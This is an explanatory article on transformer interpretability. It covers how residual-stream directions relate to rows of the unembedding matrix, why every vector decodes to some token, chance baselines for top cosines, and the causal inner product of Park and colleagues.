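# What it means for a residual-stream direction to have or lack a token counterpart

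## Residual stream, unembedding and directions

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Between the text and the probabilities, the model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those vectors represent. One quick method is to score a vector from the middle of the model against the whole vocabulary and read off the tokens with the highest scores. If the list starts with "king", "queen" and "throne", the vector may represent royalty. But the method returns a list for any vector, even a random one, so the list alone is not enough to determine what the vector represents, or whether any word captures it.

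### From token to probability

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small by current standards but has the same basic layout as its successors. Its largest version has a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of d = 1,600 numbers, so it has about 31 tokens per dimension.

The model first looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with V rows of d numbers. For the last token, "the", it takes one row and adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Newer models typically encode position during attention instead, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Either way, the result is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at this position that every layer reads from and adds to. The tokens "He" and "is" have their own residual streams.

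GPT-2 has 48 layers, and each layer makes two additions to the stream. An attention block gathers information from this position and the earlier ones and adds the result. This is the only route by which anything about "He" can reach the position of "the". A feed-forward block then works on this position alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds what comes out. Leaving aside a normalization step at the entrance to each block, one layer does this:

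$$h' = h + \text{attention}(h, \text{earlier positions})$$

$$h'' = h' + \text{feedforward}(h')$$

After 48 layers the stream therefore holds the starting vector plus 96 additions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. They also report that in models with large d, the embedding and unembedding vectors lie mostly within a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the others free for layers to pass information along. This is an early hint that much of the information in the stream may have little to do with any particular word, though the vectors do not lie entirely within those dimensions.

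After the last layer the model shifts and rescales the vector to a standard size (the final normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row of d numbers per token, which comes to about 80 million numbers in GPT-2. A token's logit, its raw score, is the dot product of its row with the normalized vector:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \text{norm}(h)$$

The softmax function turns the V logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

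$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the model's output probabilities. If "king" scores 12 and "queen" scores 10, the model gives "king" e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "queen", and the ratio would be the same if they scored 112 and 110.

Despite its name, the unembedding matrix W_U does not necessarily undo the embedding. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, as Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) note in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, but other models learn two, so each token has one vector as input and another as output. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the difference with a transformer that has no layers, only the two matrices. The best such a model can do is predict each token from the one before, so the input vector for "Barack" should give a high score to "Obama", not to "Barack". When people ask whether a vector inside the model has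 a token counterpart, they usually mean a counterpart among the output vectors, which are the rows of W_U.

### Activations and directions

An activation here means the whole vector at one position after one layer. It combines everything the model has computed at that position so far. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives varied examples of what these vectors encode, including the current word's part of speech, the length of a line in characters, the Golden Gate Bridge, and the fact that the model is being evaluated.

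A direction is a vector whose length we ignore, and it is a candidate for one ingredient of the mixture in an activation. For a unit vector u, the dot product h · u measures how much of that direction the activation h contains, and subtracting (h · u)u from h removes it. Nothing in the architecture marks the interesting directions in advance. The 1,600 coordinates aren't special either, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

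*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the expectation that directions correspond to concepts. In its account, features are properties of the input that a network responds to. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and an activation is a weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x_i is how strongly feature i is present. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The features can be complicated, non-linear functions of the text, and only the last step, which combines them into a vector, is a plain sum.

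A space of 1,600 dimensions can have only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely needs more features than that. Superposition is the idea that networks use directions that are almost at right angles, of which there are vastly more. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors demonstrated it in small networks trained to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were active all the time, a network with five dimensions kept only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The drawback is interference, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active together, though, and the ReLU can remove small overlaps.

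These are toy networks on synthetic data, and the paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that, in theory, the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if a linear function must be able to read out each one. A vocabulary has 50,257 tokens or a similar number. If a model stores more features than that, some of them cannot have a token of their own.

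### What "linear" means

People use "linear" for several claims. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three of them. In the subspace sense, the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". In the measurement sense, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates indicates whether a text is English or French. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the activation for "He is the" changes the prediction from "king" to "queen". They proved that a suitable inner product (the rule that defines angles in the space) unifies the three senses. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding, while most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle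 of the network.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the vectors in these claims are different kinds of object. A steering vector is a displacement, which is added to an activation. A probe is a set of weights that multiplies an activation to give a score. Both are lists of d numbers, so they look alike in code. But if the units of one coordinate change so that all its values double, the displacement's entry in that coordinate doubles too, while the probe's entry has to halve to keep the score the same. The angle between the two changes even though nothing about the model has. A row of W_U is the same kind of object as a probe, since the model uses it to compute a score. Asking whether a displacement "points the same way" as a token's row therefore assumes a choice of inner product.

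Some features may need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and that moving an activation along the circle changes the output in predictable ways. Lee and colleagues count this as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a direction. Yao and colleagues say it is compatible with linearity because a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear object. The disagreement is largely about the meaning of "linear", and on either reading the circle makes it harder to match single directions to single tokens.

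The answer can also depend on how the researcher describes the feature. In an experiment described in the survey, Nanda and colleagues used linear probes on a small GPT that had learned to play Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99%. Lee and her co-authors conclude that a claim of linear representation is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They add that researchers must specify whether they are claiming that the information is present or that the model uses it, since a successful probe shows only that it is present.

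### How researchers find directions

The simplest recipe needs only averages. Run the model on texts that involve some concept and on comparable texts that do not, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no concept})$$

Whatever the two sets of texts share cancels out. This leaves a concept vector, along with anything else that differed between the sets, so the choice of texts matters a lot. Yao, Li and Liu discuss a well-known case in which Arditi and colleagues obtained a direction for refusal this way. Adding the vector to the stream and removing its direction from the stream both worked as interventions. The vector's length mattered only when adding it.

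A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that finds directions without anyone naming a concept first. It takes an activation h, computes a long list of coefficients a_j, and approximates h as a sum of learned directions, a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …. Each f_j is called an SAE feature. There are more features than dimensions, but training pushes most of the coefficients to zero, so only a few features contribute to each sum. If superposition is roughly right, this should separate the features that the model has superposed. The survey by Lee, Canby and colleagues includes examples such as a feature for words beginning with "w" in the small model Pythia-70M, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turn up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model's output shifts towards the bridge. People attach such labels afterwards, usually by looking at the texts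 on which a feature is active.

Neither method uses the unembedding, so one has to check whether a concept vector or an SAE feature lines up with a token.

### The logit lens

The usual way of checking dates from 2020, when a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, tried something very simple on GPT-2. Take the activation after some intermediate layer ℓ and treat it as if the last layer had produced it:

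$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

This is the logit lens, which can be applied to a whole activation or a single direction. In practice, people read only the top few tokens because, as Dar and colleagues remark, nobody can read through a sorted list of 50,000. On ordinary text, the output often made sense. After "aut" in "autoregressive", the top token was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "GPT-3, an", the output in some layers included "enormous" and "massive", which were wrong but reasonable.

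It is less obvious why this should work. A common justification is that the residual stream has what Elhage and colleagues call a "deeply linear structure", since every layer just adds to it. Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, replies that this justifies very little. Although a late activation is the sum of all earlier additions, adding a vector v at layer 10 does not simply change the activation at layer 30 by v, because every block in between receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly. The architecture guarantees a linear relation between the stream and the logits only at the last layer. Hewitt grants that additive methods often work, and suggests that residual connections make such behaviour easy to learn. He objects to treating an empirical regularity as a guarantee, and his objection seems correct.

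The regularity also has exceptions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues also warn that even where the lens seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. Later lenses are meant to correct for this. One of them, the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues, estimates how a layer's vector affects the output on average.

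Suppose a lens prints "king" for a vector from the middle of GPT-2. The vector might represent kingship, or it might only reflect a temporary prediction of the next word. It might also represent something no word expresses, with "king" scoring slightly higher than the other 50,256 tokens. Whether the vector means "king" depends on which test one applies. Alignment with the unembedding requires the direction to point nearly the same way as the row for "king" in W_U. Causal effect on the logits requires that adding the direction to the stream raise the logit of "king", directly or through later layers. Verbalizability requires that the model can use the word "king" to express what the direction represents when relevant, whether or not it is about to do so.

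## Why every vector has a nearest token

Researchers often name an SAE feature by applying the logit lens to its direction. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, tokens such as "Food" and "food" get high scores, and the feature gets the label "food". However, having a top token doesn't show that a vector has a token counterpart. A finite list of scores always has a maximum, so even random noise decodes to a token.

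### A model with two dimensions

Suppose a model used vectors of only two numbers and had three tokens, whose rows in W_U have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A direction halfway between two rows is 60 degrees from each, and no direction is farther than that from its nearest row. Every direction therefore has a cosine of at least 0.5 with some token. About 42% of random directions lie within 25 degrees of one of the three tokens, so it is not unusual for a direction to have a cosine of 0.91 with its nearest token, such as "king".

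A direction at 59 degrees scores 0.52 on the first token and 0.48 on the second. The first token wins, but it would be odd to say that the direction stands for it. In a LessWrong post on the geometry of the residual stream, Guda calls winning a "margin condition". The winner's logit has to beat every other token's, which depends on the vector's angles to many rows. A vector can even score below zero on "king" and still decode to "king" if it scores lower on everything else. Guda concludes that a token winning is not evidence that the model stores the token along that token's row.

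*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (2026) reports a theoretical result that even a randomly initialized output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. If random rows can do this, a correct top token is weak evidence of how the rows relate to what the model represents.

### What chance produces in high dimensions

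Intuitions from two dimensions are a bit misleading, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has far more room. If the token rows in the smallest GPT-2 (d = 768, V = 50,257) pointed in random directions, the cosine between a random direction and any one row would be roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, or about 0.036, so most tokens would be almost at right angles to the direction.

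But the lens reports the best of 50,257 cosines. The chance that one normally distributed number exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), so the largest of V such numbers should be near the point where V · e^(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t and dividing by √d gives

$$\text{best cosine} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln V}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10.8}{768}} \approx 0.17$$

This estimate is slightly too high because it omits a factor in front of the exponential. With that factor included, the expected highest cosine is about 0.15. Noise alone typically produces a cosine that high with the best-matching token in the vocabulary, even though the odds of reaching it with a token chosen in advance are less than 1 in 50,000.

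The baseline depends much more on the model's width than on its vocabulary size, which enters only through a logarithm. The same calculation gives about 0.11 for the largest GPT-2, which has 1,600 dimensions, and 0.07 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions and 128,256 tokens. If the models' rows were random, a cosine of 0.12 would be unremarkable in the small GPT-2 but very surprising in the Llama model.

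In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) compared real vectors with random ones. The real vectors came from the second matrix of the feed-forward blocks, where each is what a single neuron adds to the stream. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each vector and noted any pattern shared by at least four of those tokens. In GPT-2, they connected 37% of the real vectors' top tokens with a concept, compared with 16% for ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. In WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

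The real vectors clearly did better than chance, which is decent evidence that many of them relate to words. But people also found patterns in the random vectors, and the kind of pattern depended on the vocabulary. The students found no semantic or syntactic concepts in WikiLM's random vectors, so the patterns they saw there must have been names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. Semantic concepts were the better way to tell real vectors from random ones in GPT-2, where they covered 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens and 4% of the random vectors'.

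### Why the baseline has to be measured

The formula assumes that the rows of W_U are independent and equally long, but real rows are neither. Many tokens are near-duplicates, such as "king", "King" and " king". If their rows are close together, a random direction near one of them is also near the others, so the list of nearest tokens looks coherent by accident.

Elhage and colleagues found that rows also crowd into part of the space. In the extreme case where all of GPT-2's rows lay within 300 of the 768 dimensions, a random direction inside those 300 would have a best cosine of about 0.24, and a direction in the remaining 468 would have a cosine of exactly zero with every token. Both values are far from the formula's 0.15. The directions that researchers test aren't spread evenly through the space, so the choice of random directions to compare them with matters.

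The length of a token's row affects its score whenever the readout uses the dot product, as the logit lens does. For a random direction, the standard deviation of a token's score is proportional to the length of its row, so the tokens with the longest rows are the most likely to get extreme scores. These may be odd tokens, since *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens the model is unlikely to generate, whatever the prompt, tend to have longer rows.

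The remedy is to measure the null distribution by generating thousands of random vectors, putting each through the same readout as the vector of interest, using the model's actual W_U, and recording its best score. The random vectors should resemble the real ones in every property except the one being tested. Geva and colleagues matched the mean and standard deviation, and one could also match the correlations between coordinates.

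Real activations have biases that random vectors won't reproduce. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) read each layer's top predictions with the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, and sorted them by how common the token is in text. The ten most common tokens dominated in early layers, and rarer, more fitting tokens replaced them in later layers. If an early activation decodes to "the", this may only mean that the model has little information so far and "the" is a good guess. Other activations from the same layer would therefore make a better baseline than random vectors.

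### No vector is orthogonal to every token

A direction u is almost never orthogonal to the whole vocabulary, even when its top tokens look like a jumble. Orthogonality to every token would require W_U u = 0, which is a system of 50,257 equations (one per token) in only 768 unknowns. If W_U has full column rank, meaning that none of its columns is a linear combination of the others, the only solution is u = 0.

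Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) provide good evidence on the rank in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, although their aim was to find the width of models they could only query from outside. They collected the full list of logits for more than d random prompts and counted how many independent directions those lists spanned. This count can't exceed the rank of the unembedding. It was within one of the true width for five of the six models they tested, including 8,192 out of 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. The exception was GPT-2 Small, with 757 out of 768.

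The missing dimensions in GPT-2 Small are directions that barely move the logits. A singular value decomposition of W_U ranks residual-stream directions by how far a unit step along each one moves the logits, and the singular value is that distance. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Small's singular values drop sharply to near zero around the 755th. They call the directions beyond that point an effective null space, and they found neurons that write to it and change the model's confidence without favoring a particular token. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) counts 40 dimensions in the same model's effective null space, about three times as many as either of the other estimates. The count depends on the cutoff chosen for "effectively zero", and no cutoff is uniquely correct.

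A direction that scores low on every token can still affect which token ranks first. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example "She poured the milk into the ___", where "cup" and "glass" may have almost equal logits, so a tiny change in the difference between them is enough to reverse their order.

To test this, Xu took the final activations of ten models and replaced the part lying along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values with its average over other documents. He compared the result with random changes of equal length. The logits moved less than they did under the random changes, but on average the predicted probabilities changed several times as much. The most probable token changed in 25–48% of documents, depending on the model, against 10–29% for the random changes. A tenth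 of the documents accounted for most of the extra prediction error, and Xu studied only the last layer of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Still, dismissing these directions because of their low scores would miss a large part of what separates the leading candidates.

Two kinds of direction have no effect on the output because of the arithmetic around W_U. The first kind adds the same amount to every logit, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A direction that scored exactly 5 on every token would be far from orthogonal to the vocabulary, but the common factor e⁵ would cancel. A given model may have no direction that scores exactly the same on every token, but many directions shift all the logits by a shared amount as well as changing their differences. The sensible fix is to subtract the average over the vocabulary from each token's score, as Xu does before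 computing any singular values.

The second exception comes from LayerNorm, the kind of normalization that GPT-2 uses:

$$\text{norm}(h) = \frac{h - \text{mean}(h)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(h) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here mean(h) and var(h) are the mean and variance of the d numbers in h, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ multiplies each coordinate by its own learned value from γ. Adding the same number to every coordinate of h changes neither h − mean(h) nor var(h), so LayerNorm removes the direction (1, 1, …, 1). GPT-2 also applies LayerNorm at the entrance to every block, so nothing in the model responds to this direction. Multiplying it by the raw W_U would still produce a ranked list of tokens. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

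Outside these special cases, every direction has some relation to the vocabulary, so having a token counterpart is a matter of degree. It depends on how the direction compares with similar directions that have no particular connection to the token.

### The winner depends on the scoring rule

There are several reasonable ways to score a vector against a row, and they can disagree about which token is nearest. The dot product equals the cosine multiplied by both lengths:

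$$w_i \cdot u = |w_i| \, |u| \cos\theta_i$$

The length of u is the same for every token, but the length of w_i varies, so a longer row can have a higher dot product with u than a row that points in exactly the same direction as u. Suppose that u is (1, 0), the row for "king" is (1, 0), and the row for "the" is (2, 2). The cosine with u is 1 for "king" and 0.71 for "the", but the dot product is 1 for "king" and 2 for "the".

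Researchers use both rules. *LatentLens* (2026), which studies models that take images as input, describes one readout that ranks tokens by cosine with the input embeddings and another, the logit lens, that ranks them by dot product with the unembedding. In both cases the top tokens serve as labels. The choice of rule isn't always important. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) artificially split words into pieces and tested whether the activation at the last piece could retrieve the original word. Both rules gave similar accuracy across layers, with a peak in the middle layers. These were averages, though, and the two rules may still disagree about a particular vector. The dot product is the natural choice for predicting the next token because it is what the model computes, while cosine is closer to what people mean by "points the same way".

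Centring W_U, which means subtracting its average row from every row, shifts all of a vector's dot products by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. It can still change the ranking by cosine, because it changes the rows' lengths and angles.

Reversing the sign of a vector reverses the whole ranking, so the lowest-scoring tokens become the highest-scoring ones. For this reason, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, displays both the tokens that a feature promotes most and those it suppresses most, as in the analysis in *SCOPE* (2025). Sometimes the lowest-scoring tokens are the more informative ones. *Backward Lens* (2024) applied the logit lens to gradients, which indicate how training should change a model's weights, and found that most gradients for the second feed-forward matrix ranked the target token among the least probable. This makes sense because training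 subtracts the gradient, which reverses the ranking.

Normalization can also change which token is nearest. The division in LayerNorm affects all tokens equally and keeps their order, but the multipliers γ can change it. For the direction (1, 1), with rows (1, 0) for "king" and (0, 1.2) for "queen", "queen" scores 1.2 and "king" scores 1. If γ doubles the first coordinate, "king" scores 2 and becomes the nearest token. In real models the multipliers can be far more uneven. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that a Gemma-2 model's stored normalization weights range from about −1.10 to 81.50. Gemma-2 adds 1 to each, so the multipliers range from about −0.10 to 82.50. At least one coordinate therefore changes sign, and another is multiplied by more than 80. The paper treats a lens that leaves out this step as incorrect.

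*Backward Lens* found that vectors close to zero decode to much the same tokens as the zero vector. This is probably because the ε in the denominator keeps such vectors small after normalization, so the constant β determines the ranking. In a GPT-2 model, rescaling the vectors before applying the lens produced more tokens related to the target, "Paris", and fewer puzzling ones such as "VIDIA".

### What a useful criterion has to add

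The first addition is a margin over the baseline for random directions. In the idealized version of GPT-2 Small, fewer than 1 in 1,000 random directions would have a best cosine of 0.20, so a single direction that reached it would deserve attention. But the baseline rises with the number of directions searched. The best match among 10,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.21, so picking the best match from 10,000 SAE features requires a higher threshold. The margin over the second-best token also matters, unless that token is a variant of the best one.

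The rest of the list helps when no single token stands out. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined steering vectors from models that had learned to behave safely or riskily. Many of the top ten tokens for one safety vector were words for caution, in English and other languages. Such a list is more convincing than one made up of variants of a single word, because shared spelling can't explain it. The researchers judged the tokens by hand across ten layers. Many layers gave readable lists for the safety and risk vectors, but the vectors for other tasks did not appear interpretable. Such hand judgments need a control, since the students in Geva's experiment found some patterns in random vectors.

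A counterpart should also be consistent across contexts. Multiplying u by W_U can't test this, because the resulting list of tokens is the same for every text. The effect of adding u to an activation depends on the activation. Suppose adding u raises the logit of "king" by 3 relative to all other tokens, which multiplies its odds by about 20. If "king" and "queen" were tied and nothing else was likely, "king" now has a probability of 95%. But if "king" had a probability of one in a billion, the output barely changes. One has to add u in many contexts and check whether the same tokens rise each time.

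Finally, the token has to be relevant to what the model does with the vector. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranking. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as reversing the sentiment of a sentence, can steer the model even where the logit lens fails to decode the correct answer from its activations.

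## Alignment with the unembedding

By the geometric criterion, a direction u has a token counterpart if it points nearly the same way as one token's row in W_U, and much more closely than chance would produce. In the smallest GPT-2, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its best-matching row, so a direction with a cosine of 0.8 with the row for "king" would easily meet the criterion, while one whose best match was 0.17 would fail.

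### What alignment measures

Suppose some layer adds αu to the residual stream. Unless a later layer cancels it, αu is still part of the stream at the end, where the final normalization divides everything by σ, the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates. Its direct contribution to the logit of token i is then roughly

$$\Delta z_i \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sigma} \, w_i \cdot u$$

For a fixed length of u, this is largest when u points along w_i. Alignment therefore measures how efficiently a direction raises one token's logit through the direct path, with no layers in between.

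The rows of W_U have to include the multipliers γ from the final normalization. In a model with separate input and output matrices, doubling one multiplier and the matching entry of β while halving the matching column of W_U would leave every logit the same but change the cosines with the bare rows.

After the last layer, the direct path is the only path, so alignment is a sensible test there. At layer 10 of 48, another 38 layers can still act on u. One of them might write the row for "king" when u is present, in which case u leads to "king" without resembling its row. Yao and colleagues object more generally to using a direction from one layer unchanged in another just because both layers use vectors of d numbers.

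Even perfect alignment can mean different things at different depths. GPT-2 uses one matrix for input and output, so at the position of the word "Paris" the stream starts as the row for "Paris" plus a position vector. There, that row's direction indicates that the current word is "Paris". After the last layer, the same direction indicates that the next word is likely to be "Paris".

### How alignment develops with depth

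Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, applied the logit lens to what each attention or feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, then measured the angle between the resulting list of 50,257 scores and the model's final logits. The models had 12 layers and were the same size as the smallest GPT-2. Nine training runs that differed only in their random seed produced five usable models, and the main results are averages over those five.

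Attention's additions were at an angle of 75 to 96 degrees to the final logits in every layer. The feed-forward additions stayed near 85 degrees for most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees at the end. The model's final predicted token became the top-ranked token and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average, but only from the last layer at 39% of positions.

Oskin concludes that the model does its intermediate work in "directions the unembedding throws away". The angles don't show this, because they compare each addition with the eventual prediction, not with every token. Suppose there are four tokens, the final logits are (3, −1, −1, −1), and an attention block's scores are (0, 2, −1, −1). The dot product is 0 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 0, so the angle is 90 degrees, even though the block gives the second token its highest score. Its addition could even lie along that token's unembedding row.

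A vector at right angles to every row of the unembedding would add nothing to the logits, but very few directions in GPT-2 Small come close to this. An angle of 85 degrees to the final logits doesn't show that a vector is one of them. Oskin's own breakdown of the logits suggests otherwise, since it describes the parts of each addition that don't support the answer as promoting other tokens, and these parts largely cancel by the end.

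It is safer to conclude that what the middle layers write has little to do with the eventual prediction. Two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to 90 degrees apart anyway. Oskin warns that it is easy to read too much into such angles, but the paper's matched controls are for other experiments.

An attention head computes a value vector at each position and adds a weighted average of these vectors to the stream. In the most informative of those experiments, Oskin rotated the value vectors towards the read-out (the direction of the model's prediction) and compared the increase in prediction error with that from random rotations of the same size. The increase was 64 times as large at 10 degrees and 84 times as large at 20 degrees. At 40 degrees the ratio fell to 16, because a rotation that large harms the model in any direction.

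When each position kept its own rotated value without averaging, the ratios dropped to 1.05 and 1.14, so the harm comes from mixing values across positions. Oskin proposes that the model keeps predictions out of the values because averaging would blur the predictions of different positions together. This is plausible, and it would explain why attention's additions are so poorly aligned with the answer. It requires the values to be unrelated only to the predictions, not to all tokens. Feed-forward blocks do no averaging, but their additions were just as far from the final logits in layers 1 to 7. Oskin suggests that these blocks write in directions poorly aligned with the read-out because the content they work on is already in such directions.

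Two further results help explain why the criterion fails in earlier layers. Concept directions rotated together by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next, so a fixed row of W_U can't stay aligned with a concept at every depth. Oskin also aligned two models trained from different seeds by their unembeddings and found that their concept directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as for random orientations. If the rows of W_U determined a model's concept directions, aligning the rows should have brought those directions closer together.

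Oskin found that the last few feed-forward blocks added most of the answer's logit, and that the best-fitting rotation accounted for only 38% of the change between layers 8 and 11. This suggests that the last layers do more than rotate an answer that the middle layers already hold. A lens that corrects for each layer's coordinates may still predict the answer from a middle layer, but that wouldn't mean the answer was already there.

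Training can align a model's middle layers with the output. Oskin penalized the angle between each layer's decoded scores and the final logits, and 6 of 15 runs gave usable models. Their streams came within about 13 degrees of the final logits, and their perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 19.5, against 19.2 for the ordinary models. But the feed-forward blocks contributed about +9,100 to the answer's logit and attention about −8,100. These contributions largely cancel, so a huge score for "king" in one block's output may have almost no net effect.

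These findings come from one author's work on one kind of model, with 125 million parameters and a single training corpus. Oskin describes the blurring explanation as an inference from the rotation experiment. It is unknown whether larger models behave the same way.

### Closeness depends on the inner product

Yao and colleagues point out that comparing an added direction with a row of the unembedding matrix requires a choice of inner product. Restricting the criterion to the last layer doesn't remove this problem.

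Suppose an activation direction and the unembedding row for "Paris" are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Multiplying the first coordinate of every final activation by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every row by 10 changes the direction to (10, 1) and the "Paris" row to (0.1, 1). Every logit stays the same, but the cosine drops to about 0.2.

Park and colleagues state this in general form. For any invertible matrix A and constant vector b, replacing each unembedding row w with Aw + b and each final activation h with A⁻ᵀh shifts every token's dot product by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it provides no basis for treating the ordinary cosine as the meaningful one.

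Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, but they say that anyone drawing a broader conclusion from those angles should first show that the angles are stable across training runs. A real transformer can't realize every possible A, because its normalization restricts the coordinates, though it can realize some, such as the trade-off between γ and W_U.

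### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that puts the directions of two concepts at right angles if the concepts can vary independently, which they call being causally separable. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't make both changes at once.

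To get a formula, they assume that knowing one such property of a randomly drawn word reveals almost nothing about the other. Learning that a word from the vocabulary is French, for example, tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This ties the inner product to the covariance of the unembedding rows:

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b, \qquad \Sigma = \text{Cov}(w)$$

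Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the rows, with every token counted equally. Using this inner product is the same as whitening the rows (rescaling the space until they vary equally in all directions) and then taking the ordinary dot product. The assumption leaves d numbers in the formula free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for simplicity.

They also distinguish two representations of the same concept. The unembedding representation, r, is the shared direction of differences between rows, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". Its dot product with an activation tells you how strongly the model favors "queen" over "king". The embedding representation, s, is the difference between the final activations for contexts such as "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England". ("Embedding" here refers to the vector for a whole context, not to the input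 matrix.) Adding s to an activation changes the concept and leaves separable concepts alone. The causal inner product connects the two:

$$s = \Sigma^{-1} r$$

A test of this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 covered 27 concepts. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. A second test computed s for male-to-female from the unembedding rows alone and added it to the final activation for "Long live the". The top token changed from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2, and by 0.4 "king" had left the top five.

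Most pairs of concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques this work and a follow-up to it, reports as its main finding that the same orthogonality appears "practically everywhere", including where it shouldn't. Random directions in a space as large as LLaMA-2's are nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening can make directions more orthogonal. This objection doesn't affect the steering result, which doesn't depend on orthogonality between concepts being rare.

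### Is the row for "Paris" the direction that carries Paris?

The model uses the unembedding row for "Paris" to score "Paris". For a given length, adding this row raises the "Paris" logit more than adding any other vector. But it also raises the logits of tokens with similar rows, which may include "London" and "France", so it may not be the best vector to add if you want the model to output "Paris".

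Suppose instead that you want to raise the logit of "Paris" by a fixed amount while disturbing the rest of the vocabulary as little as possible. For an added vector u, the variance of the logit changes across all tokens is uᵀΣu. Minimizing this while holding w · u fixed, where w is the row for "Paris" minus the average row, gives

$$u \propto \Sigma^{-1} w$$

This has the same form as Park and colleagues' formula. It downweights directions with high variance across all the rows, since a step along those would also change the logits of many other tokens.

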